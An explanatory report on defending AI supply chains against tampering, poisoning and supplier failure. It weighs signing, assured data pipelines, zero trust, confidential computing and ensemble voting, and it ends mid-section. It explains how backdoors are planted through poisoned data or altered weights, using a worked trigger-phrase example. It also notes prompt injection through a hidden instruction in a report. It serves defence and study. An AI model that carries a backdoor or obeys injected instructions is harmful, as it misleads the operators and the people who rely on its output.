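# Distributed models, assured data pipelines and zero-trust designs as defences against AI supply-chain risk

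## What can go wrong in an AI supply chain

An AI supply chain consists of the data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services used to build and run an AI system. Very few organisations own all of it. A bank or an army that wants a language model usually licenses one from a developer, which trained it on web pages written by many different people, using chips that a second company designed and a third manufactured. The model may then run in a data centre owned by yet another party. A fault or an attack at any of these points can reach the buyer's system, and the buyer often has no way to detect it.

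| Part | What it includes | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Web text, licensed collections, human labels, the buyer's own records | Website owners, data vendors and labelling firms such as Scale AI; the buyer, for its own records |
| Models | Trained weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's answers) and adapted versions of them | Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral |
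| Software | Training frameworks, code libraries, programs that serve the model to users | Largely open-source projects, with some commercial vendors |
| Infrastructure | Data centres, cloud computing, storage | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud |
| Hardware | Chips and the machines that make them | NVIDIA and AMD (design), TSMC (manufacture), ASML (chip-making machines) |
| Outside services | Fine-tuning, file conversion, hosting, monitoring | Specialist firms, and often the big infrastructure companies |

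Most of the company names in the table come from *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), which presents a large public map of who supplies whom. The researchers started from 36 model developers, searched news stories, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract every business relationship it could find. After cleaning, 4,520 organisations remained. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all participants' shares. Its reciprocal is the number of equal-sized participants that would give the same result. The 740 companies in chips and computing were as concentrated as about 18 equal ones, the 1,204 in models as about 28, and the 559 in data as about 38. These shares count reported relationships, not money, and the search began with model developers, so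 the exact figures deserve little weight. The researchers think revenue figures would probably show more concentration.

The same map scores organisations by how far upstream they sit. TSMC scored 1.60, while the US military, at −0.67, and US federal agencies, at −0.70, were close to the bottom of the list. Buyers in that position depend on other people's decisions and on more code than any buyer will read. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, examined 48 open-source projects typical of a working AI system and found that together they pull in 11,508 software packages, or about 392 million lines of code.

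Suppose a military network runs a language-model assistant that reads incoming reports and flags the urgent ones for a duty officer. A commercial developer trained the underlying model. A contractor fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) using several years of reports that staff had marked "urgent" or "routine". Somebody then copied the finished weights onto the secure network. These steps are ordinary, and an adversary would want the assistant not to flag certain reports.

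### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in training data to change what a model learns. The attacker does not need to break into the developer's computers. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes one cheap method in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and put different content there.

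Some poisoning just makes a model perform worse, which testing may well reveal. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model misbehaves only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger might be a small square of white pixels in a photograph or an odd phrase in a text. It needs to be rare in normal use, or users would set it off by accident and expose the attack. NIST reports that poisoning can make a language model summarise wrongly whenever a request contains the trigger phrase.

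An attacker could target the report-flagging assistant by getting a batch of reports into the contractor's archive. Each describes a real emergency but contains the phrase "seasonal bridge inspection" and is labelled "routine". The model learns to label any report containing that phrase "routine", whatever else the report says. It handles all other reports as well as before, and the acceptance test misses the attack because it includes no reports with the phrase.

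An attacker can install a backdoor by poisoning training data. Someone who runs the training, or who has the weights afterwards, can also install one by changing the weights directly.

### BadNets and the purchased model

The idea that a purchased model can itself be malicious goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Earlier work on poisoning mostly assumed an attacker who could influence part of the training data. *BadNets* assumed an attacker who controlled the whole training process, because training had become so expensive that many people paid someone else to do it or downloaded a finished network.

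In their set-up a customer sends a network design and training data to an outside trainer and receives weights back. The customer tests those weights on held-out examples and accepts them only if accuracy reaches some target $a^*$. The malicious trainer therefore wants weights $\Theta_{adv}$ that satisfy two conditions:

- on the customer's held-out examples, accuracy is at least $a^*$;
- on any input that contains the trigger, the answer differs from the one an honestly trained network would give.

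These conditions hardly conflict, because the held-out examples contain no triggers. The attack can therefore succeed even if the customer is careful.

The first test of the attack used handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner of the image as the trigger. When the aim was to turn one chosen digit into another, the backdoored network's error on ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points above the clean network's, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of images with the pixel. The second test used a detector trained on US traffic signs, with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. There were three versions of the detector, one for each sticker design (a yellow square, a bomb and a flower), and each read more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and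 photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the detector without a backdoor and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the backdoored ones, close enough to pass a check of average accuracy. But in the version with the bomb sticker, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who compared accuracy on each type of sign with that of a detector without a backdoor might have become suspicious, but customers who outsource training seldom have such a detector.

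Retraining did not remove the backdoor either. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored US sign detector on clean Swedish signs, as a customer adapting a downloaded model would. The retrained detector scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a detector adapted from a model without the backdoor. When the trigger sticker was present, its score fell to 61.6%, against 70.2% for the other detector. The backdoor still worked, but less strongly. Gu and colleagues could strengthen it by amplifying the neurons that responded to the sticker, though this somewhat reduced accuracy on clean signs.

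These were small image networks, and the attacker controlled all of their training, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to modern language models. Backdoors remain a problem in those models, however, and nobody can remove them by checking the weights one by one and deleting the bad ones. NIST cites research in which backdoors in pre-trained models persisted after users fine-tuned them, and even after additional safety training. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of security in AI-written software, still describes backdoors in training data and third-party models as hard to find and harder to remove.

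### Three levels of risk

It helps to separate three levels at which the supply chain can fail, because a remedy for one often does nothing for another.

Artefact-level risk is the risk that somebody swaps an artefact, alters it or hides malicious code in it. An artefact is any file that passes along the supply chain, such as a dataset, a set of weights or a software package. *BadNets* describes how little attention people paid to this risk in the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of pre-trained models. One model's page listed a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, that did not match the file on offer. The page had 49 stars and 24 comments, but none of the comments mentioned the mismatch. The paper speculates that the maintainer had updated the model and forgotten to update the hash. Another 22 pages listed no hash.

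In the assistant's case, an attacker intercepts the contractor's sound weight file on its way to the secure network and replaces it with one for a model that flags nothing from a particular unit. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), an industry guide, lists this kind of tampering during transfer or storage among the main threats to models. The usual defence is a digital signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that a signature lets the recipient confirm that a model came from the expected publisher and that nobody has tampered with it since. If the network checks the contractor's signature before loading the file, the swap fails unless the attacker has also stolen the signing key.

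The file that people run is often not the file that the developer signed. Many users run a quantised copy, a compressed version that stores the weights less precisely, and a third party has usually made it. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest third party can put a backdoor in its copy and then sign that copy with a valid signature. Users could detect this by repeating the conversion from the original weights and comparing the results. However, of 198 of the most-downloaded repositories in one common format, none recorded enough for an outsider to do so. This looks more like poor record-keeping than a technical barrier, because in a trial on four repositories, seven of eight files came out identical to the last bit once the missing settings were supplied.

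If the original weights already contain a backdoor, however, an untampered conversion carries it over, and repeating the conversion exactly reproduces it. Liu and Tsai say their method cannot detect this case, which belongs to a different level.

Model-level risk is the risk that a model, delivered exactly as its maker released it, has learned harmful or hidden behaviour. The assistant with the poisoned archive is an example. Its weight file is the right one, and the signature verifies. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, notes that provenance (the record of where a file came from and what has happened to it) does not by itself detect a backdoor that an authorised builder inserted. The assistant's situation is arguably worse, because the contractor signs in good faith, unaware that anything is wrong.

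Cesarano and Monperrus attribute the difficulty to the type of file. Engineers can work out what a script does by reading it, or rebuild a software package from its source, but they can do neither with the weights of a trained model, and inspecting the weights does not reveal how the model will behave. NIST similarly says that ordinary vulnerability scanning helps with some supply-chain risks but that finding a poisoned model requires new methods. In the meantime, it suggests designing applications on the assumption that the model is an untrusted component.

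Supplier-level risk is the risk that a supplier withdraws, restricts, changes or abuses a model that others depend on. It can arise even when no file is corrupt and the model has no hidden behaviour. For example, if the assistant sends each report to a model on the supplier's own servers, the supplier could replace that model with a newer one that misses some urgent reports when given the same instructions. The supplier could also end the contract, and the assistant would then stop flagging reports. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 gave military buyers a concrete example of this risk.

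Silent changes to rented models have already happened. Cesarano and Monperrus recall a widely cited test in which the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, with no earlier version for customers to return to and no public list of changes. The test dates from 2023, covered one narrow task and doesn't show how good current models are. It does show that customers who rent a model have no file to sign, compare or keep. Holding a copy of the weights removes the risk of silent replacement, though the supplier may still end the licence or stop providing updates. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of the parties in AI supply chains, observes that an application built around one model's quirks may also be expensive to move to another.

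The levels can overlap, but they need different remedies. A supplier that deliberately trains a backdoor into its product is both abusing its position and creating a model-level risk. A hash check can't protect a buyer from a cancelled contract, and adding a second supplier doesn't help against the poisoned archive if both suppliers' models learned from it.

### The three designs on offer

A distributed model architecture uses several models, or trains one model in several places, so that no single model, dataset or supplier decides the outcome. An assured data pipeline records and checks the data's origin, its integrity and every change made to it between its source and the trained model. A zero-trust design checks every request, wherever it comes from, and grants only the access it needs.

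There are fairly clear ways these designs could help around the model, such as keeping a swapped file off the network or having a replacement ready when a supplier leaves. The harder case is an assistant that has learned to ignore reports about bridge inspections, even though an honest contractor delivered it unaltered. The evidence needs to show whether any of the designs makes such hidden behaviour less likely or easier to find, or whether they only limit the damage it does.

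## How the three designs work and what each claims to prevent

Officials have made most of their claims for these designs in two sets of joint guidance. The US National Security Agency (2025) issued the first, on the data that organisations use to train and run AI, in May 2025 with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) issued the second, on the AI supply chain as a whole, in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026 with agencies from seven other countries, including the United States. The revision added advice on quarantining data and testing how models perform (Australian Signals Directorate, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, 2026).

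Both documents are lists of recommended practices. Together they cover the steps of an assured data pipeline, recommend zero trust for the computers that handle AI data, and advise using ensembles against poisoning. They explain what each practice is for but give almost no measurements of how well it works, so they are best read as statements of what the designs should do.

### One dataset through an assured pipeline

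The contractor's archive of military reports is a good test case. Suppose the attacker added the poisoned reports before the contractor began checking the archive. These reports describe emergencies but are labelled "routine", and each mentions a "seasonal bridge inspection".

The contractor first has to decide whether to trust the source. Both sets of guidance recommend using authoritative providers, and the NSA and its partners add that buyers should consider requiring formal certification that the data contains nothing known to be compromised. Nobody can certify the open web, so for crawled pages the agencies suggest checking whether sites agree. A developer might accept an image and its caption only if the same pair appears on many websites, so an attacker would have to plant it on many of them. The report archive is easier to trust because it comes from the military's own staff.

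The next step is to quarantine outside data. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise keeping it on isolated machines, running automated tests for malicious content and poisoning, and moving it to internal systems only after it passes. They also advise having a person review it for obvious errors. The May 2025 guidance also recommends removing statistical outliers and repeating the cleaning before every round of training.

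These are the only steps in the pipeline that examine what the reports contain. A person who read one of the planted reports would see an emergency labelled "routine" and might correct it. A program that looks for outliers could easily miss the error, because the text is ordinary and only its pairing with the label is wrong. The agencies describe the filtering of web-scale training data as a best-effort activity for which they cannot yet prescribe precise methods.

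Once the archive has passed, the contractor computes its hash. A hash function $H$ turns a file $x$ of any size into a short string $H(x)$, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, changing one letter gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Anyone who has recorded $h = H(x)$ can therefore check a later copy $x'$ by testing whether $H(x') = h$.

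Hashes can stop one kind of poisoning, in which an attacker buys expired domains that appear in a dataset of image addresses and replaces the images. According to the May 2025 guidance, controlling enough of such a dataset to poison it costs roughly $1,000, and as little as $60 for one called COYO-700M. If the curator recorded a hash of every image when compiling the list, the downloader can discard any image that no longer matches its hash.

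Wikipedia is harder to protect with hashes. It publishes copies of its pages at known times, so an attacker can make a false edit just before a page is copied and leave editors no time to undo it. The official copy then contains the false text, and its hash matches. The agencies cite an analysis that found as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia open to this attack. They suggest copying pages in random order or freezing edits until somebody has reviewed them. Hashes would also fail to detect the poisoned reports, which were in the archive before anyone computed a hash.

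A hash also doesn't show who computed it. If the archive and its hash sit on the same server, an intruder who replaces one can replace the other. A digital signature addresses this with two linked keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer's software combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches that hash, and nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the private key. The NSA and its partners recommend that the original dataset be signed, that each person who changes it sign the new version, and that the signature methods be designed to withstand quantum computers.

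The signed versions go into an append-only record. If the contractor corrects a label or crops an image, the corrected item becomes a new entry with a note of the change, and the old entry stays. Each entry commonly includes the hash of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks every later link. The Coalition for Secure AI says a record of training data should include the exact version, origin and hash of each source, and every transformation. The record should also include the proportions in which training draws on different sources, say 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. An attacker who can't alter the data might still raise the share of a compromised source.

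Before training starts, the training program checks the database's certificate, a signed statement that links a public key to its owner. Under the May 2025 guidance, the contractor should abort the training and audit the whole database if the check fails. The check would stop an attacker who added the bridge reports to the stored archive after the contractor had signed it, unless that attacker also had a signing key. It would not stop the attacker in the example, whose reports arrived before the signing and carry the contractor's signature.

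The March 2026 guidance acknowledges this limit. Hashes and signatures, it notes, show "integrity against the source" and do not cover changes that somebody made to the data before publishing it. A formula in *Zero Trust for AI Systems* (2026), a proposal for extending zero trust to AI, illustrates the point. It divides a dataset into $n$ segments and defines a Dataset Authenticity Index,

$$\mathrm{DAI} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V(D_i, H_i),$$

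where $V$ equals 1 if segment $D_i$ matches its signed hash $H_i$ and 0 if it does not. A score of 1.0 counts as complete integrity, and any lower score triggers an investigation. The poisoned archive scores 1.0, because every planted report is exactly as it was when the contractor signed it.

The agencies expect more from lineage tracking, which would record every change to a dataset since its creation, though they describe it as still in development. With such a record, the contractor might notice that one account had filed the whole batch in a single week. If the attacker had spread the reports over several genuine accounts, the record would look normal. Once somebody discovered the attack, it would still show where the reports came from and which models had been trained on them.

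### Signing and listing the finished model

Training produces new files that need their own checks. A language model usually consists of weights, settings and a tokeniser, which splits text into pieces the model can process. In the format that Maruseac and colleagues describe, the producer lists all the files and their hashes in a manifest, then signs it. This avoids a separate signature for each file and lets a recipient detect a mismatched set. According to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a later paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), the recipient verifies the signature, recomputes the hashes of the files on disk and accepts the model only if they all match the manifest.

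A signature can also cover statements about the model. CoSAI distinguishes claims about integrity (this model has this hash), about provenance (this process produced it from these inputs) and about other properties, such as a test score. Each claim identifies who made it, and the buyer decides whose claims to accept. A producer can still sign a false test score, but the buyer can later prove who signed it and stop trusting that producer.

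An insider could alter the weights between the end of training and publication, so CoSAI advises producers to sign the files as soon as they exist. It also advises checking the signature again just before loading the model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes an open-source project that automates the signing. The training program obtains a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature goes into a transparency log, so if a rogue employee signs a model in the company's name, the company can find the entry.

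CoSAI says that signing alone does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Google (2025) makes a stronger claim, that signing and checking at every step guarantee that users can trust the model if the training infrastructure is trustworthy. That condition is too weak if "infrastructure" means only the computers. The contractor's machines could be perfectly secure and still train the backdoor into the assistant from poisoned data in the archive.

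The signed model then goes into a model registry, a list of the exact versions the organisation has verified, tested and approved. The March 2026 guidance recommends that every new version pass these checks before use and undergo further performance tests afterwards. It warns that the comparison is worthless if somebody has also tampered with the test data. The assistant's test data is intact but lacks the trigger phrase, so the backdoored version enters the registry with good scores.

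Buyers who want to know what they are getting can ask for an AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, a list of the datasets, models and software in an AI system. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the cybersecurity agencies of seven large democracies, published a list of minimum contents in May 2026. It has seven groups of entries:

- the document itself, including its author and signature;
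- the whole system, including how data moves between its parts;
- each model, with its hash, producer, training methods and any earlier model from which it derives;
- each dataset, with its hash, origin, method of collection and labelling;
- infrastructure;
- security measures;
- performance and security metrics.

For the report-flagging assistant, the AIBOM would name the commercial developer's model, the contractor's fine-tuning and the report archive. Every entry could be accurate without revealing the backdoor. The list becomes useful when somebody discovers a problem elsewhere. If investigators find that the archive is poisoned, every organisation with a complete AIBOM can check whether it runs a model trained on the archive. The entry on earlier models would also show a buyer when two apparently separate products share a base model, which matters if the buyer hopes that one will catch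 the other's mistakes.

The minimum contents of an AIBOM are voluntary, and its author may mark some entries, such as a hash, as unknown. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group itself considers an AIBOM "not sufficient" on its own and wants organisations to connect it to tools that scan for known vulnerabilities. Those tools look for catalogued flaws, so they would miss a backdoor that nobody has found.

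### Zero trust, one request at a time

An assured pipeline controls what goes into a system, while zero trust controls what people and programs can reach once the system is running. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by NIST as SP 800-207, is the standard account. It contrasts zero trust with networks that check people at the edge and then let them reach much of what is inside. It compares these networks to an airport, where everyone who has passed security can walk about the boarding area. An intruder who gets through the check has the same freedom. Zero trust assumes that an attacker is already inside and moves the checks as close as possible to each database, service or device.

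Three components handle an access request. The policy engine grants or refuses it, using the organisation's rules and information about the user, the device, past behaviour and current threats. The policy administrator carries out the decision by opening or closing the connection. The policy enforcement point sits between the user and the resource and lets only approved traffic through. Under the principle of least privilege, the rules give each person or program only the access its task requires, such as permission to read a file but not delete it. Network segmentation supports this by putting resources in separate sections, each behind its own gateway, so that someone who breaks into one can't move freely to the next.

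Suppose the duty officer opens a laptop at night and asks the assistant for urgent reports. Software on the laptop sends the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. The engine checks that the officer's account has the right role, that the login used a second factor such as a security key, and that the laptop has its latest updates. If these checks pass, the administrator sets up an encrypted connection to the gateway in front of the assistant. The connection closes when the work is finished, time runs out or a security alert occurs. The officer needs a new decision from the engine to access the personnel database.

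The assistant also needs access, because it has to read the incoming reports. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* proposes giving an AI agent its own identity, linked to the user it works for, and preventing it from doing anything that user may not do. An enforcement point checks each action separately. The assistant might be allowed to read tonight's reports and label each one, but have no access to personnel files, the internet or the archive. If an attacker hid instructions in a report telling the assistant to send files elsewhere, the enforcement point would refuse the connection.

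Now suppose a report about a collapsed bridge contains the phrase "seasonal bridge inspection", and the assistant reads it and labels it "routine". The assistant is allowed to do both, so there is no forbidden access to block. Rose and colleagues describe a similar limit for people, since someone who steals valid credentials can still reach whatever the account may reach. They expect unusual access patterns to reveal some of these intruders, but a wrong label does not change the access pattern.

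A model update passes through more checkpoints. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* places enforcement points where data enters, where training runs, at the model registry, at deployment and in front of the running model. When the contractor retrains the assistant, the first checkpoint authenticates the source of any new reports and checks their integrity, and the second confirms that the training job may use the archive. The registry accepts the new weights only with a valid signature, and moving them from the test environment to the live one requires approval and another check. If an intruder puts different weights on the file server, the registry rejects them because they lack a valid signature. The contractor's own update passes every checkpoint even if the archive is poisoned.

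These enforcement points for AI came later. SP 800-207 was a guide to office networks and cloud services, and *Zero Trust for AI Systems* points out that it never mentions models or the origin of training data. It does discuss software agents that help run security systems. Rose and colleagues warned that an attacker might trick such an agent into doing something the attacker had no permission to do, which fairly describes a problem that language-model agents have today.

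The basic design is practical, and NIST later worked with 24 collaborators to build working examples from commercial products. But if the policy engine fails or an administrator misconfigures it, an entire organisation may lose access to its systems. Rose and colleagues also warn that products from different vendors may not exchange information in a common format, which can make it very expensive to leave a vendor that has a security problem. An organisation that adopts zero trust to control its suppliers may therefore come to depend heavily on the supplier of its zero-trust software.

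### Confidential computing

Organisations routinely encrypt data on disks and networks, but a computer normally has to decrypt the data in memory to use it, and anyone who controls the machine could then read or change it. Confidential computing protects the data at this stage. The processor sets aside a region of memory, called a secure enclave or trusted execution environment, and encrypts it with keys that stay inside the chip. Other programs, the operating system and the cloud company's administrators cannot read the data inside.

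The owner of the data also needs evidence that a distant machine really has such a region and is running the right program in it. The process that supplies this evidence is called attestation. If the contractor rents a cloud machine to fine-tune the assistant, it works roughly as follows:

1. The machine loads the training program into the enclave, and the chip computes the program's hash.
2. The chip signs the hash with a key that its manufacturer built in, and sends the result to the contractor.
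3. The contractor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it expected.
4. If they match, the contractor sends the key that decrypts the archive inside the enclave.

The May 2025 guidance recommends enclaves to keep sensitive data secret and unaltered during processing. Google's argument for signing depends on the training having run on trustworthy infrastructure, and an enclave's attestation gives some evidence that it did. The contractor still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the enclave's design. An enclave that receives the poisoned archive will also train on it, so attestation confirms that the approved program ran but doesn't show what the model learned.

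### Does zero trust suit training?

Caroll and Burt (2021) argue in *How to Put Zero Trust Principles to Work for National Security* that zero trust works for finished models but not for training them. Least privilege assumes that an organisation can say in advance what each person needs. They argue that data scientists seldom know this in advance and tend to ask for everything available. If the policy engine grants these requests, it barely limits access, but if it refuses them, the model may be worse or never get built.

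They write for Immuta, which sells software for controlling and monitoring access to data, so they have a commercial interest in recommending their remedy, which is to track where data came from and who uses it. The difficulty they describe is still real. For example, a team developing the report-flagging assistant might not know at first whether weather records or maintenance logs would help.

Under a zero-trust design, a training team can still have wide access to data inside a closed environment. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* would separate training from testing and live use, and would grant access to training data by role, project and classification. The Coalition for Secure AI similarly recommends strict limits on access to critical data, with identity checks and logs. Permission to read data can also be granted without permission to change it. A training program may need to read the entire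 archive, but it doesn't need to change the archive or connect to the internet. Removing those two permissions makes it harder for a compromised training program to poison the stored data or send it to an outsider.

This answers a good part of the objection, but wide read access still exposes more data if a member of the team is dishonest, and logs may reveal a leak only after it has happened. The dispute also doesn't affect the bridge reports. They entered the archive before the training team asked for anything, so stricter rules for the team would not have kept them out.

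### Four kinds of distribution

People use the word "distributed" for at least four arrangements, and a claim made for one often doesn't hold for another.

The simplest approach is to buy models from several suppliers. The military network could license a second language model and switch to it if the first developer ended the contract. This is meant mainly to reduce supplier-level risk, and it works only if the second model is ready to take over, with its own instructions, tests and security approval already in place. The March 2026 guidance suggests addressing the same risk in contracts, through continuity requirements, audit rights and a clear division of responsibilities. Buyers can also compare answers from two suppliers' models, but only if they run both rather than keep one in reserve.

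An ensemble runs several models on the same question. Two sets of government guidance recommend ensembles against data poisoning, but for different reasons. In May 2025, the NSA and its partners described separate models that reach a consensus. Poisoned data may affect only some of the models, so the majority can still give the right answer. In March 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners described training models on different datasets, or different parts of one, and comparing the results. A model trained on compromised data should give noticeably different answers, which prompts developers to investigate.

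Both reasons depend on how the contractor divides the data. Suppose the contractor trains three assistants, each on reports from different years, and all the reports in the attacker's batch come from one year. When the report about the collapsed bridge arrives, two assistants label it "urgent" and one labels it "routine". The majority is right, and the disagreement gives developers something to investigate.

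If the contractor instead shuffles the archive before dividing it, each assistant receives about a third of the planted reports. That may be enough for all three to learn the trigger. If they do, they all answer "routine" and there is no disagreement to notice. The same happens if the contractor divides the archive well but builds all three on the same backdoored base model. The guidance says only that poison "may" affect a subset, whereas a mathematical guarantee for the vote needs a firm limit on how many models the poison can reach.

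Comparison can miss a backdoor even when the data is properly divided. The three assistants agree on ordinary reports, so a developer who compares them on a test set without the trigger phrase sees nothing wrong. Catching the backdoor would require running all three side by side on live reports, which takes roughly three times the computing power of running one. The March 2026 guidance acknowledges that ensembles are complex, need more resources and may not be practical where the risk is low.

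Federated learning trains one model in several places. Imagine that three bases hold reports they may not share. A coordinator sends each base the current model, each trains it on local reports, and each sends back its changed weights. In the basic method the coordinator takes an average,

$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k,$$

where $w_k$ are the weights from base $k$, $n_k$ is the number of reports it used and $n$ is the total. The coordinator then sends out the new model and repeats the process.

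The May 2025 guidance lists federated learning only as a privacy technique, because the reports stay where they are. The same document puts its advice on ensembles under the heading "collaborative learning", which could be confused with federated learning. An ensemble keeps its models separate until they vote, whereas federated learning averages them into one. If one base has poisoned reports, their influence goes into the average, and no independent model remains to outvote the result. The coordinator also can't inspect the reports, so any quarantine and testing has to happen at each base.

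The last arrangement puts models on many edge devices, such as vehicles, sensors or laptops in the field. Its main benefit is that each device can keep working when its connection to a central data centre fails. If every device runs a copy of the same model, however, one model still decides the outcome, and a backdoor in it is present on every device. Poor connections also weaken the other two designs. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* lets disconnected devices use stored access rules and postpone some verification, so a device might work for a while under rules that headquarters has already changed.

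### The claims side by side

The table lists what official guidance and other proponents claim for each design, without assessing whether it works. "Partly claimed" means the claim covers only some cases or only the resulting damage.

| Design | Artefact-level risk | Model-level risk | Supplier-level risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assured data pipeline | Claimed: hashes and signatures expose altered files | Partly claimed: testing and provenance may catch some poisoned data | Not claimed |
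| Zero trust | Claimed: unauthorised users and unsigned models stay out | Partly claimed: limits what a harmful model can reach | Not claimed |
| Confidential computing | Claimed: prevents tampering during processing | Not claimed | Not claimed |
| Models from several suppliers | Not claimed | Partly claimed: only if somebody compares their answers | Claimed: another model can take over |
| Ensemble trained on separate data | Partly claimed: a swapped model may give different answers | Claimed: the other models outvote or expose a poisoned one | Not claimed |
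| Federated learning | Not claimed | Not claimed: its purpose is privacy | Not claimed |
| Models on edge devices | Not claimed | Not claimed | Partly claimed: local copies keep working if a central service stops |

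## What can be proved about voting, combined training and hidden backdoors

Government guidance recommends ensembles because poisoned data "may" affect only some of the models. For one kind of ensemble, researchers have proved an exact figure for this protection. They have also proved that a vote can't correct weaknesses that most of the models share, and that a dishonest trainer can hide certain backdoors from any practical inspection. The report-flagging assistant meets only some of the assumptions behind these proofs.

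### A vote with a guarantee

The standard method, *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), splits the training data into $k$ parts, trains one model on each part, and returns the answer that most models give.

If the contractor dealt out reports to the parts in order, inserting one report near the start would move every later report into a different part and change all the models. Levine and Feizi therefore use a hash function that assigns each example to a part based on that example alone. They also sort each part and fix the random seeds, so that the same examples always produce the same model. Adding or removing one example then changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote.

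Suppose 51 assistants read the report about the collapsed bridge, and 40 answer "urgent" while 11 answer "routine". An inserted example can at best turn one "urgent" vote into a "routine" one, which narrows the gap by two. After 14 insertions "urgent" still leads by 26 to 25. A fifteenth could make it 25 to 26 and flip the answer. In general, if the leading answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the result survives any

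$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions, where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would not. Editing an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

Guaranteeing that a vote withstands many planted documents takes many models. Researchers have put backdoors into language models with about 250 planted documents. If 250 such documents could turn a unanimous vote of 500 models into a tie, a guarantee that holds however ties are broken needs at least 501 models that all agree. If one of the 501 dissents, the guarantee covers only 249 documents.

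The contractor can use this result without a clean archive. A 40 to 11 vote means that any archive within 14 changes of the present one would give the same answer, including the original clean archive if the attacker made no more than 14 changes. The guarantee also covers backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, provided that the trigger alone wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. But each input has its own guarantee. The assistants might agree almost unanimously on ordinary reports but split narrowly on one that mentions a "seasonal bridge inspection", and the contractor would discover the narrow split only when such a report arrived.

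If the attacker planted 200 reports, a hash would probably spread them across nearly all of the 51 parts, making the guarantee useless. If those reports all had dates from the same year, dividing the archive by year would confine them to one model's training data. The same calculation would then use the number of poisoned years instead of poisoned reports, but relying on it requires confidence that the attacker couldn't file or backdate reports in other years.

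More models also mean less data for each. Levine and Feizi measured what this costs on three sets of images:

| Images | Number of models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived on at least half of test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Small photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
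| Small photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Small photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 reduced the protection on the photographs. Each model was then trained on only about 200 pictures, learned little from them, and often gave different answers from the others. Training on one graphics processor (GPU) took about 75 minutes in total for 50 models and five hours for 1,000. Running the models is a bigger problem than training them, because every input has to go through every model.

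The trade-off is much less severe if the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then learn general features from all the images, and only the labels need to be divided among them. With 1,000 models, this version reached 89.0% accuracy on the photographs and, for half of them, withstood 392 changed labels. It would not cover the bridge reports, because the attacker wrote the reports as well as their labels.

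The trade-off may be unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate learning needs at least $n$ clean examples, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate only about $N/n$ poisoned ones, whatever the method. If the assistant needs 1,000 reports to learn its job and the archive holds 50,000, the limit is 50, to within a constant factor. If the conjecture is true, partitioned voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that its models learn as efficiently as possible. Refinements still help in practice. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes one that reuses each training example in several models according to a fixed pattern.

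### Voting with language models

The guarantee was designed for models that choose one label from a list. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and changing an early token can change everything after it. Many changes are harmless, since "Clean the surface" and "You should clean the surface" mean the same thing. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore separates two guarantees. "Stability" means the attacker can't change the output at all, and "validity" means the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output.

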